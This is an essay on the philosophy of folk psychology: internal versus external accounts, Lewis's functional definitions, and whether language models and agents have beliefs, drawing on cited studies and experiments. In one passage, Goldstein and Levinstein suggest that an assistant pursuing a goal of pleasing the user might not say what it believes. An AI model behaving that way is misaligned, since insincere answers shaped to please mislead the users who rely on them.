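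The little man seems to need a mind of his own to read the book, so Fodor replaces him with a staff of simpler men. One oversees grasping the laces, and others under him flex fingers or search for something that looks like a lace. A psychologist keeps dividing the work until only elementary operations are left, which the nervous system can carry out without instructions.

The person wearing the shoes doesn't need to know what the book contains. Similarly, people could hold a theory of mind tacitly, even though nobody taught it to them the way Jones taught his.

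For some skills, the little man might need two books. For solving physics problems, one might contain the laws of physics and the other instructions for applying them. The laws are true or false, but instructions, such as "Cross the left end over the right" for tying a knot, only work well or badly.

The colleague's book of facts might contain the statement that people who want to attend a meeting turn up on the day they believe it is on. A book of rules might instead contain a rule to expect someone in the meeting room on whatever day she has in her calendar. He would make the same prediction with either book, but only the book of facts contains a claim that an eliminativist could dispute.

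### Why the platitudes are not the whole book

Stich and Ravenscroft think the little man's book is unlikely to be a list of the generalisations people accept, such as the one about the scorpion. Anyone who accepts the generalisation about Henry's pet will accept endless others like it, and the brain surely does not store them all separately. It more likely stores a few abstract principles from which they follow. The list would also be incomplete, because a full account of how people predict one another would need many principles that nobody can state or would recognise. Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar provides a precedent. If he is right, most people would need a crash course in linguistics to understand the rules they use to judge their own sentences.

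The name "folk psychology" could therefore refer to whatever is in the book, or to the generalisations that people accept. Stich and Ravenscroft call an account internal if it takes folk psychology to be part of the mechanism that produces the five capacities, and external if it does not. They say that on an external account, folk psychology "ain't in the head".

The two can differ considerably in content. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, people tend to assume that someone with a baby face lacks physical strength, social status and intellectual astuteness. If the mechanism in their heads makes that inference, it is part of folk psychology on an internal account, even though there is no reason to think baby-faced people are less astute. But few people would state it as an obvious truth about the mind, so an external account would leave it out.

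### Two external readings and the parallel with grammar

On one external reading, folk psychology is the collection of platitudes about the mind, which are generalisations that nearly everyone accepts and knows that others accept. Stich and Ravenscroft take the term "platitudes" from the philosopher David Lewis, who used platitudes to define words such as "belief". Since the collection would be large and untidy, another option is to reserve the name "folk psychology" for a more abstract theory that organises the platitudes and entails them, perhaps with the help of other common knowledge. This theory might use concepts that ordinary people have never heard of.

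Linguists disagree in a similar way about what a grammar is. A grammar should entail most of speakers' judgements about which sentences are grammatical. Some theorists, including Stich in 1972, require only this and simplicity. Chomsky and Fodor also require a grammar to state the rules that speakers have in their heads and use when they talk. An external account of folk psychology is like Stich's 1972 view of grammar, and an internal account is like Chomsky's.

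The comparison shows a problem for external accounts. Several quite different grammars may fit the same judgements equally well, and the same could happen with folk psychology. In one theory, belief might be all-or-nothing, so that a person either believes the meeting is on Tuesday or does not. In another, she might have some degree of confidence that it is on Tuesday, and believe it when her confidence is high enough. Both theories could entail the familiar platitudes. If neuroscientists then found nothing in the brain that worked like a degree of confidence, they would have a case against the second theory but not the first. An eliminativist who wants to refute the theory behind the platitudes may therefore find that there is no single theory to refute.

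### Internal readings and the eliminativist's target

Internal accounts differ over how the brain stores its information. If the little man has both books, "folk psychology" could mean the whole knowledge structure or just the book of facts. Strictly speaking, only the book of facts can be true or false, not the whole structure.

If the little man has only a book of rules, Stich and Ravenscroft say, it makes no clear sense to call folk psychology false, and the eliminativist's argument fails. They caution in a footnote that rules may presuppose things that are false. For example, an instruction to expect someone on Tuesday if she believes the meeting is on Tuesday makes no claim, but it is a strange instruction to follow if nobody believes anything. This caveat matters because people also use the rules to produce descriptions, such as "She thinks it's Tuesday", which are false if there are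 no beliefs. So even if folk psychology is all rules, eliminativism could still be true, though the eliminativist would need another argument for it.

The last possibility is that there is no book. The mechanism might be a neural network, or a mental model, which represents a situation without using sentences. Some networks translate easily into statements. The berry network from the previous section is one of them, because multiplying out its six weights gives a single formula:

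score = 0.75 × redness + 0.25 × softness

For the red berry, this gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, as before. The formula is a claim about berries, and it could be wrong. If a network were much larger and applied a further function to each sum, someone could still write out the arithmetic, but there might be no single best way to turn it into claims about the subject. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that if the colleague's folk psychology is a network of this second kind, it is neither true nor false.

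| Reading of "folk psychology" | Can it be true or false? | Does the eliminativist have a target? |
|---|---|---|
| External: the collected platitudes | Yes | Yes |
| External: a theory that systematises the platitudes | Yes | Yes, but there may be many equally good theories |
| Internal: the whole knowledge structure, rules and propositions together | Only in part | Yes, the propositions |
| Internal: the propositional part alone | Yes | Yes |
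| Internal: rules and no propositions | No | No, unless the rules presuppose something false |
| Internal: a network or mental model that translates into propositions in one well-motivated way | Yes | Yes |
| Internal: a network or mental model with no such translation | No | No |

The bottom row is especially awkward for Paul Churchland. He came to think knowledge consists of the connection weights in a neural network, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites him for the view that the brain represents folk psychology in such a network. That network is harder to call a false theory the less it resembles a set of sentences.

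An eliminativist could reply that a representation can be inaccurate without containing sentences. Old sea charts showed islands that did not exist, and these drawings could mislead a sailor even if he read none of the words. If a network is a kind of map, as Churchland thought, then folk psychology might be an inaccurate map that marks beliefs where there are none. Stich and Ravenscroft do not consider this reply, and it weakens their verdict on networks. But the eliminativist would have to explain what makes some feature of a network a mark for belief, which is hard if the network has no well-motivated translation.

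### Simulation theory

All the internal readings so far assume that people store information about how minds work. Simulation theorists such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman think that people may not need to. According to Stich and Nichols in *Folk Psychology*, Gordon and Goldman deny that an internally represented theory plays a central part in describing and predicting people, and hold that we use ourselves as a model instead.

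The colleague could predict the user's movements in this way:

1. He imagines himself in her situation, pretending to believe that the meeting is on Tuesday and to want to attend it.
2. He feeds these pretend beliefs and desires into his own decision-making system.
3. The system produces a decision to go to the meeting room on Tuesday.
4. He does not act on the decision, but predicts that she will.

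He doesn't need a law about how beliefs and desires lead to action, just as an engineer can test a model wing in a wind tunnel without solving the equations of airflow. But the method works only if he pretends to have the right beliefs and desires and her decision-making system works much like his. The second assumption is fairly safe for another person but much less safe for the calendar assistant.

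Stich and Ravenscroft regard simulation as a genuine alternative to a stored theory, although they doubt that it fits the experimental evidence on how people acquire and use these skills. They ask what would happen to eliminativism if the simulation account were right. Gordon, Goldman and, in 1992, Stich and Nichols all thought that eliminativism would collapse, because if people have no theory in their heads, they have no false theory there. Stich and Nichols compared this argument to jujitsu, since the eliminativist says that beliefs are the posits of a false theory, and the simulation theorist answers that this theory is itself the posit of a false theory.

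By 1994 Stich had changed his mind, largely because of Ravenscroft's arguments. Simulation theory is about the mechanism that produces people's predictions. People who predict by simulation would still agree with the generalisation about scorpions if asked, and a philosopher could build a theory that entails what they agree to. That theory would be folk psychology on an external account, and it might be badly wrong. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that if simulation theory is true, eliminativists must adopt an external account but need not give up their position.

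It is also unclear whether simulation does without a stored theory. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the philosopher Gareth Evans's test for whether a system possesses a rule. On this test, a system that always outputs "x" when it receives "x and y" represents the general rule only if the same mechanism handles every such step. By a similar test, the colleague's decision-making system might count as a theory of decisions, since one mechanism takes him from many beliefs and desires to his choices. The difference between simulating and theorising would then largely disappear.

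Maibom (2000) thinks people invite this result by calling any body of knowledge a theory. She would keep the word for lawlike generalisations whose terms refer to things that explain the data, as in science. She also denies that folk psychology is tacit, because people readily agree with its generalisations, often volunteer them and combine them freely with other things they know. Her argument is convincing for generalisations like the one about scorpions, but Stich and Ravenscroft had already granted that people have conscious access to those and argued that other principles must be behind them.

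### Pust's criticisms

In *External accounts of folk psychology, eliminativism, and the simulation theory*, Pust (1999) argues that Stich and Ravenscroft are wrong about what their distinction implies for eliminativism. One of his criticisms is that eliminativists either cannot target the collected platitudes at all or cannot target them separately from the theory that systematises them.

This is partly right. A collection of platitudes can contain falsehoods, so it is a target in a weak sense. But it is hard to see how a neuroscientist could contradict "someone who wants a beer usually orders one" until somebody works out what the platitudes together imply about the causes of behaviour, and anyone who does that is already building a theory. The two targets are still logically different. If a platitude is false, every theory that by itself entails it is false too. But a theory can also be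 false when all the platitudes are true, as in the example about degrees of confidence. An eliminativist who refuted the platitudes would therefore not need to settle which systematisation was right.

Pust also argues that whether a systematising theory is open to attack depends on "internal" factors. The parallel with grammar gives this some support, since when several grammars fit the same judgements, an obvious way to choose between them is to ask which one speakers have in their heads. If we also need facts about people's brains to choose the right version of folk psychology, then the external account depends on the internal one. This is a serious problem for an eliminativist who attacks a deep notion that appears in only one systematisation. It matters much less if he attacks something that every acceptable version shares, such as the claim that people have beliefs, because there is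 then no need to choose between versions.

Pust's remaining criticism is that, if simulation theory is true, eliminativists cannot save their position by attacking an external account. An example from cycling shows why he might be right. To turn left at speed, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Many cyclists would say that they turn the handlebars to the left, but they can turn left even though this theory is false. If the colleague ascribes beliefs by simulation, the generalisations he accepts about belief might likewise describe a skill that does not depend on them. Showing that the generalisations were false would then not show that there are no beliefs.

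Stich and Ravenscroft can answer Pust's objection if the platitudes fix what "belief" means, as Lewis thought. Then, if the platitudes are false enough, nothing counts as a belief, however people ascribe beliefs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many philosophers of language reject Lewis's approach and separate a theoretical term's meaning from its role in a theory. If they are right, Pust probably is too. Stich and Ravenscroft partly anticipated the difficulty when they admitted that an external target might not be very interesting, since it may have little to do with how people actually predict and explain behaviour.

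### Later names for the distinction

Ravenscroft later replaced the words "internal" and "external" with labels he considers more informative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, he follows Stich and Nichols (2003) in calling the internal account the "mindreading approach" to folk psychology and the external account the "platitude approach". "Mindreading" here means the capacity to predict and explain behaviour and to ascribe mental states.

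Maibom uses the same labels but defines them differently. She takes folk psychology to be the practice of ascribing mental states, and an internal account to be any explanation of what causes people to make those ascriptions. She therefore counts simulation theory as an internal account, whereas Stich and Ravenscroft say that if simulation theory is true, there is no folk psychology in the internal sense. The disagreement is about words, since both sides agree that someone who ascribes mental states purely by simulation has no theory in their head.

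### The distinction is about the interpreter

Stich and Ravenscroft's distinction concerns only the interpreter. When the colleague says that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, either account of his folk psychology, internal or external, is compatible with judging the assistant by its behaviour and with judging it by its underlying processing.

| | Behavioural criterion | Processing criterion |
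|---|---|---|
| **Internal account** | His folk psychology is a mechanism in his brain. His remark is correct if the assistant's actual and possible replies fit it. | His folk psychology is a mechanism in his brain. His remark is correct only if the right kind of process in the network also produces those replies. |
| **External account** | His folk psychology is the set of generalisations that he and others accept. His remark is correct if the assistant's actual and possible replies fit it. | His folk psychology is the set of generalisations that he and others accept. His remark is correct only if the right kind of process in the network also produces those replies. |

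A 1944 experiment shows the difference between explaining why people ascribe mental states and deciding whether they are right to. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that almost everyone, when asked what they had seen, ascribed propositional attitudes to the shapes. People seem to have a largely automatic tendency to do this, and a good internal account should explain it. But nobody concludes that the shapes wanted anything. The current entry similarly says that people may ascribe thoughts to a chess program using exactly the same mechanism they use for one another, and mean it literally, and still be wrong every time.

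Papers on language models use similar terms with other meanings. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) discusses the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief. It uses "internalist account" for the view that success on the task should depend on the processes behind the answer as well as on the answer itself. This view is close to the processing criterion and concerns the system taking the test. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses "LLM folk psychology" for the beliefs and desires that a language model might have. To assess these, it examines whether the model has internal representations and dispositions to act. In Stich and Ravenscroft's sense, having a folk psychology would mean being able to interpret others, or accepting generalisations about them.

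The two distinctions are related in one way. If the platitudes fix what "belief" means, their content helps determine what the assistant must be like to have a belief.

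## Does common sense require anything of a thinker's inner workings?

David Lewis thought that common-sense platitudes about belief fix what "belief" means, and devised a method for working out what they require of a believer. Common sense supports the behavioural criterion if the platitudes concern only what a believer takes in, says and does, but it supports some form of the processing criterion if they also concern causes inside the believer.

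### Lewis's detective story

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a murder mystery. A detective tells a story about three conspirators he calls X, Y and Z. For example, Y set a time bomb, and X gave Z a lead pipe. His listeners have never heard these names, and he doesn't explain them, but they follow him easily. X is whoever did everything X does in the story. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

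The detective could have avoided the names by saying that there are three people of whom the story is true. Philosophers call this version the Ramsey sentence of the story. If T[X, Y, Z] is the whole story, its Ramsey sentence is

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

which means that some x, y and z fit the story. Lewis defines the names as referring to the only three things that fit.

He thinks that "belief" and "desire" work like the detective's names. Here the story is the set of platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and bodily movements cause one another, and a belief is whatever state has the causes and effects that the platitudes attribute to beliefs.

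### Three platitudes about a meeting

The full collection would be enormous, but three platitudes are enough to show how the method works:

- Receiving an email that puts the meeting on Tuesday tends to cause the belief that it is on Tuesday.
- That belief, together with a desire to avoid clashes, tends to cause a warning about Tuesday's dentist appointment.
- That belief also tends to cause the belief that Thursday is free, which tends to cause an offer of Thursday to anyone who asks for a free day.

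We join the three with "and", then put a variable in place of each mental term: *x* for believing that the meeting is on Tuesday, *y* for wanting to avoid clashes, and *z* for believing that Thursday is free. This gives:

> There are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that receiving the email tends to cause *x*, *x* and *y* together tend to cause the warning, *x* tends to cause *z*, and *z* tends to cause the offer.

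The sentence no longer mentions beliefs or desires, so a researcher can check it against a language model without first deciding whether the model has any. The obvious candidate for *x* is a pattern of activations the network produces when processing the email. The researcher could alter this pattern and see whether the warning and the offer of Thursday both disappear. For *y*, she might look at the effect of a prompt instruction to avoid clashes, or at something that later training put into the weights. For *z*, she would need a further pattern that *x* helps produce.

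A network could give the right outputs and still fail this check. For example, one group of units might process the email and produce the warning, while a separate group processes it again and produces the offer. Neither group's activity leads to both the warning and the offer, so neither is *x*. On Lewis's definition, then, whether the assistant believes that the meeting is on Tuesday seems to depend on its processing as well as its outputs.

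Someone who prefers the behavioural criterion can reply that the combined activity of the two groups fills the role, because Lewis defines a mental state as the state "of whatever sort" that has the right causes and effects. The email causes this combined state, which leads to both the warning and the offer. If any combination counts, nearly every system with the right outputs will contain something that fills the role. But *x* has to cause *z*, and the state of the whole network can't cause a part of itself. Platitudes about how one belief leads to another therefore require some separate inner steps, although they leave open how separate the steps must be.

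They also leave open what the states consist of. Lewis expected to identify people's mental states with neural states by an argument like this:

- The belief that the meeting is on Tuesday is whatever state fills a certain causal role.
- In the colleague's brain, a certain neural state fills that role.
- So in the colleague, the belief is that neural state.

Common sense defines a mental state by its role, and physiological research identifies the brain state that fills that role. Lewis allowed that something other than a neural state might fill it in a different organism. *Reduction of Mind* calls mental states only "contingently identical" to neural states, meaning that they are neural states but could have been something else. For a language model, interpretability research would have to show what fills the role. If it showed that something in the model fills the role of a belief, the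 user would have to accept that the assistant has that belief, just as the detective's listeners have to accept that X is Plum.

In practice the fit will rarely be exact. Lewis's detective puts the trip to the attic at 11:17, when it happened at 11:37. Strictly, the story is true of nobody, but the names still refer to the three people who nearly fit it. Lewis says the terms of a theory refer in the same way, provided that the nearest fit is near enough and nothing else fits equally well. He admits that nearness is hard to analyse. An assistant might draw the right conclusions from the email and give the right warnings, but retain nothing of it the next morning. Two people could agree on every platitude and every fact about this assistant, and still disagree about whether it fits the platitudes closely enough to count as believing anything.

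### Roles from scientific psychology

Lewis took the roles that make a state a belief or a desire from common sense. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes psychofunctionalism as the view that an empirical theory of human cognition specifies these roles instead.

Psychofunctionalism requires much more than Lewis's definition does. Suppose psychologists discovered that people take longer to recall a belief the longer they have left it unused, and that this is part of the best theory of what beliefs do. Hardly anyone would have listed it as a platitude, so a system whose states lacked this feature could satisfy Lewis's definition but not the psychofunctionalist's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a psychofunctionalist may deny that artificial systems have beliefs, because they differ so much from humans internally.

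The standard objection, which they trace to the philosopher Ned Block, is that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic. On that view, Churchland's Martian, who explains human behaviour by positing beliefs, might have no beliefs herself merely because her memory works differently from ours. A psychofunctionalist can answer by taking the roles from a more abstract science that covers people, Martians and machines alike. But someone must then decide which features of human thinking to leave out of that science, and that decision largely settles whether a language model qualifies.

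### Heavy-duty and light-duty commitments

Philosophers also disagree about what people claim when they ascribe a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Peter Langland-Hassan's terms for the two positions. On a "heavy-duty" reading, folk psychology commits people to inner items that have content and cause behaviour. On a "light-duty" reading, people can ascribe beliefs without this commitment, because the ascriptions are useful for prediction or describe patterns in conduct. Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational, is the best-known light-duty view.

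Jerry Fodor held the heavy-duty view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote his three conditions for a psychological theory to posit beliefs and desires. The theory must posit states that "are semantically evaluable", which for a belief means that it can be true or false. The states must have causal powers, and the generalisations implicit in common-sense psychology must be largely true of them. In the example of the meeting, the three platitudes require *x* to have certain causes and effects. Fodor's first condition also requires *x* to be about the meeting, so that it is false if the meeting has moved to Thursday. A follower of Lewis might say that a state with the belief's entire role, not just the part described by the three platitudes, would thereby be about the meeting.

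In their 1990 paper *In Defence of Folk Psychology*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit answered the Churchlands by arguing that folk psychology's commitments are modest. On their view, to say that someone has a belief is to say that some state in her fills the role that common sense describes, and filling that role requires no particular brain mechanism. If neuroscientists found that brains work with vectors and contain nothing like sentences, this would be a problem for Fodor's view but not for theirs.

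Their defence protects folk psychology from neuroscience by having it claim less about a believer's inner workings, but this also makes it easier for an artificial system to count as a believer. Anyone who holds, against the Churchlands, that people have beliefs but denies that any language model does has to find a platitude that people satisfy and the models don't.

Common sense might require a thinker to be conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something involves tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, as well as to act and think in certain ways. On this view, a system with all the other tendencies but no experience would be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact, we could know that its members had beliefs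 while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. We probably would say that the aliens had beliefs, but someone who agrees with Schwitzgebel could reply that we would be assuming they were conscious.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a larger system for remembering and planning. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program then adds sentences about what the agent observes to a file called the memory stream. The language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

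One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident of Smallville, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the goal explains what would otherwise be an unconnected list of conversations. They therefore think that the agent has beliefs and desires if having them depends only on how a system tends to act.

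They think the agents also meet Fodor's stricter conditions, because an agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory stream that are true or false and help cause what it does, roughly as folk psychology would lead us to expect. Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, and in their view the agents' language of thought is English. Lewis's theory gives the same result "more or less directly", because the designers meant the sentences to work as the platitudes describe. Of the theories of belief they consider, psychofunctionalism and Schwitzgebel's view are the main ones on which the agents might not have full beliefs.

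Calling a file "beliefs" doesn't put any beliefs in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends instead on what the sentences in the file cause, but a sentence causes nothing until the language model reads it. If the file contains "the meeting is on Tuesday" and the line doesn't affect how the model plans the week, the sentence does not have the role of a belief. Whether the roles are filled therefore depends on the model at the centre of the agent, and readable memories alone cannot show that the model uses them properly.

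The agents also make it harder to separate behaviour from processing. The sentence in the file is an output of the language model, as a chain of thought is, but it is an inner state of the whole agent, which stores it and later acts on it. Anyone who applies the processing criterion therefore has to specify whether they are asking about the model or the agent before they can say what is inside it.

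### Language models without a memory file

A plain language model has no file of sentences recording its beliefs, so any beliefs it has would have to be in the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein look for inner representations and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two.

They collect five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. The model's inner states should carry information about the world, affect its outputs, support reasoning of the kind folk psychology describes, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They conclude from interpretability research that language models meet all five, but also report some negative results.

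They are much less sure about dispositions to act. They point out that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires, so being limited to text need not rule these out for a model. They also describe experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as the proposer. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but after playing the proposer it asked for a smaller share as the responder.

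Coding agents are better evidence, since they can break a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change their approach when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and desires, but they caution that the goals come from the user's instructions, that each session begins with no memory of the others, and that the agent's behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from its training and prompt rather than a unified set of aims. The worry about instructions seems weak, since an employee who adopts her manager's goal still has that goal. The lack of memory is a limit of particular designs, and the Smallville agents already avoid it. The patchwork worry is harder to answer because adding a component wouldn't obviously remove it.

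A closely related problem, which they consider potentially the most serious threat, is that a small change in a question's wording can change the answer. Suppose the assistant replies "Tuesday" when the user asks when the meeting is, and "yes" when she asks whether it is on Thursday. The platitudes describe what a belief tends to cause, and here no single belief accounts for both replies.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible responses. The first is that each conversation may involve a different agent, with its own beliefs and desires. This helps if the model is consistent within a conversation, but if every rewording produces a new agent, ascribing a belief no longer helps to predict the next reply. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce the varied replies, and the assistant doesn't always say what it believes. This explains nothing if researchers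 can invoke the goal after any inconsistency, so it has to predict which replies will change.

They conclude that whether language models have beliefs and desires is still an open question. They expect that people who think belief requires inner representations will find it easier to answer than people who look to behaviour, because researchers can examine everything inside a model but have far less evidence of how it behaves than of how people behave. This goes against the usual assumption that a stricter criterion is harder to apply.

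### What do people actually accept?

All this assumes that philosophers know what the platitudes are. Lewis regarded claims about the platitudes as empirical, since they concern what people commonly believe. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he assumed, without evidence, that common sense defines mental states by their causal roles. He had philosophical arguments against other views, such as that mental states have no causal powers, but these arguments don't show that ordinary people reject those views. The encyclopedia also raises the possibility that people acquire folk psychology through culture, as they acquire literacy, in which case the platitudes may differ from one society to another.

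Some evidence suggests that people from different cultures think about machines differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Spatola and colleagues in which participants judged examples of people interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (that objects can have a spirit, for example) were more willing to ascribe thinking to the robots, but not emotion. Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to ascribe emotion, but not thinking.

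*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. People who used it more often tended to attribute more. This correlation doesn't show whether using a chatbot makes people see a mind in it or whether people who already see one enjoy using it more.

In an experiment reported in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to four groups. Three groups watched different videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and similar graphics. One video presented language models as machines and explained that they "simply predict what word comes next". Another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third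 presented them as companions and compared chatting with one to talking to a close friend. The fourth group saw no video.

Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The researchers sorted the items into three categories from earlier research. "Body" covers hunger and tiredness but also having thoughts, desires and intentions. "Heart" includes emotions, telling right from wrong and holding beliefs. "Mind" includes remembering, knowing things and having intelligence. The average ratings were:

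| Group | All items | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video (118 people) | 2.89 | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Machines (116) | 2.80 | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
| Tools (119) | 2.90 | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
| Companions (117) | 3.37 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |

The companion video raised ratings by about half a point in all three categories. It also raised ratings for the 35 capacities it had not mentioned, from 2.66 to 3.05. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference.

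The same team reports a follow-up, run nine months later with 604 people, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025). The follow-up replicated the effect of the companion video. People who had watched the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Learning how the models work seems to have made these people more careful, though it did not reliably change which mental capacities they attributed to the models.

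The result for the machine video is the most relevant to the choice between the two criteria. If people took it as a platitude that nothing that merely predicts words can think, an explanation of word prediction should have lowered their ratings. It lowered them by only 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance. This is some evidence against such a platitude, but there are other explanations. Many participants may already have known how chatbots produce text. Their ratings for thoughts and desires were also already so low that they had little room to fall. The researchers chose group sizes to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Finally, Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude from word prediction that a model cannot think, so participants who left their ratings unchanged may have been right to do so.

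A better experiment would hold the behaviour constant and change the mechanism. Participants could read identical conversations with two assistants and be told that one works out its answers from the emails, while the other looks up each answer in a vast list that its makers prepared. If people ascribed beliefs equally to both, that would suggest that common sense requires only the right behaviour. If they denied beliefs to the assistant with the list, that would suggest that ordinary people hold something like the processing criterion, whether or not they could state it.

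### From ascriptions to correct ascriptions

None of these ratings can show whether a language model has beliefs. Chen and colleagues' four groups rated the same kind of system, and a video about companionship changed nothing inside it. If everyone understood the scale the same way, averages of 2.80 and 3.37 can't both be accurate, and the experiment gives no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

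Freire and colleagues make a similar point about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s whose users read understanding into its replies. Such reactions can come from the user's own habits of interpretation. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer that the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but lasts with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a longer-lasting impression could just be a stronger version of the same illusion. The impression is therefore not proof of understanding, but it is still some evidence. A long and varied conversation is a harder test than a short one, and continuing to pass it rules out some of the simpler explanations of a system's replies.

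If Lewis is right, surveys are still useful, because what people accept about belief determines which roles a believer's states must fill. The useful questions are about belief in general, such as whether someone who recites correct answers from a list believes them. Asking people to rate a chatbot mixes their concept of belief with their guesses about how the chatbot works, and a survey can't establish whether the chatbot's states fill the required roles.

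## Can intelligence be judged from outputs and their interpretation alone?

Supporters of the behavioural criterion think that we can decide whether a system is intelligent without finding out which inner states fill which roles. Their usual argument starts from how people treat one another:

1. The colleague credits the user with intelligence because of what she says and does, although he has no idea how her brain produces it.
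2. If a neuroscientist explained how her brain does it, he would not take the credit back.
3. Systems that conduct themselves equally well deserve equal treatment.
4. So the credit does not depend on the mechanism, and an assistant that conducts itself as well as the user deserves it too.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that people judge one another's intelligence from output, not from how neurons fire, so a language model's intelligence should also be judged from its output and how we interpret it.

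The premises support less than the conclusion claims. The second premise is only about the brain. If the colleague is untroubled by what he learns about neurons, that shows working by neurons doesn't disqualify anyone, but some other mechanism still might. The third is plausible only if there is no relevant difference between the systems, and the two sides disagree about whether processing is a relevant difference. Still, given the argument, anyone who wants to treat the assistant differently from the user has to name the difference and explain why it matters.

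### What the interpreter contributes

The view also concerns how outputs are interpreted. Suppose the user asks how long Tuesday's meeting will be, and the assistant replies, "Shorter than this email thread." The reply is useless as an estimate, because an email thread has no length in minutes, but it is a rather good joke about people who needed eighty messages to arrange one meeting. The text is the same on either reading, but to read it as a joke, the user has to suppose that the assistant has registered how absurdly long the thread is and expects her to have noticed too.

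She can test her reading by asking, "But how many minutes?", so it is not arbitrary. If the assistant answers, "Probably thirty, though nobody has said," the joke reading gains support. If it explains that it worked out the length by counting the emails, she should probably give up that reading.

Sometimes nearly all the apparent intelligence in a program's output comes from the person interpreting it. Rapaport describes a conversation between the chatbot ELIZA and a user pretending to be Hamlet. Near the end, ELIZA repeated an earlier remark, which happened to fit the new context so well that the user saw the play in a fresh way. Rapaport thinks this reaction shows more about the user than about ELIZA.

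Rapaport extends the point with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand leaves a line that looks like Winston Churchill. He compares a language model to the ant, its output to the line, and the person judging it to an onlooker. The comparison suits ELIZA better than it suits a modern model. The user who takes the assistant's reply as a joke can use that interpretation to predict how it will answer her next question, whereas an onlooker who thinks the ant is drawing Churchill can't predict anything from this, because the ant won't change the picture when asked.

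### Turing's imitation game

The behavioural argument owes much to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the question of whether a computer could play the man's part satisfactorily. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

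Neither of two recent readings of Turing takes him to define intelligence as success in the imitation game. Rapaport thinks the game was about how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, not about what intelligence is. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, take Turing to be arguing from fairness that if people can't tell the human from the machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner treats good answers as a sign of understanding, but knows they can mislead her.

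A remark Turing made earlier, in 1948, causes trouble for the second premise. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in a machine where another sees none, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. So learning how a machine works does sometimes make people stop regarding it as intelligent, and those who try to debunk language models by describing how they work rely on this reaction. But Turing was describing a temptation, and a supporter of the behavioural criterion can say that the second person is wrong to give in to it, since the machine does exactly what it did before.

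### Dennett's intentional stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett turned this way of judging into a theory of belief. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) explains his three strategies for predicting a system. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers or evolution designed it to. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its senses, needs and history, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, we expect a thirsty animal that can see a pool to walk towards it, unless it has also seen a predator there. Someone playing against a chess computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance and ask whether the machine wants to capture her bishop.

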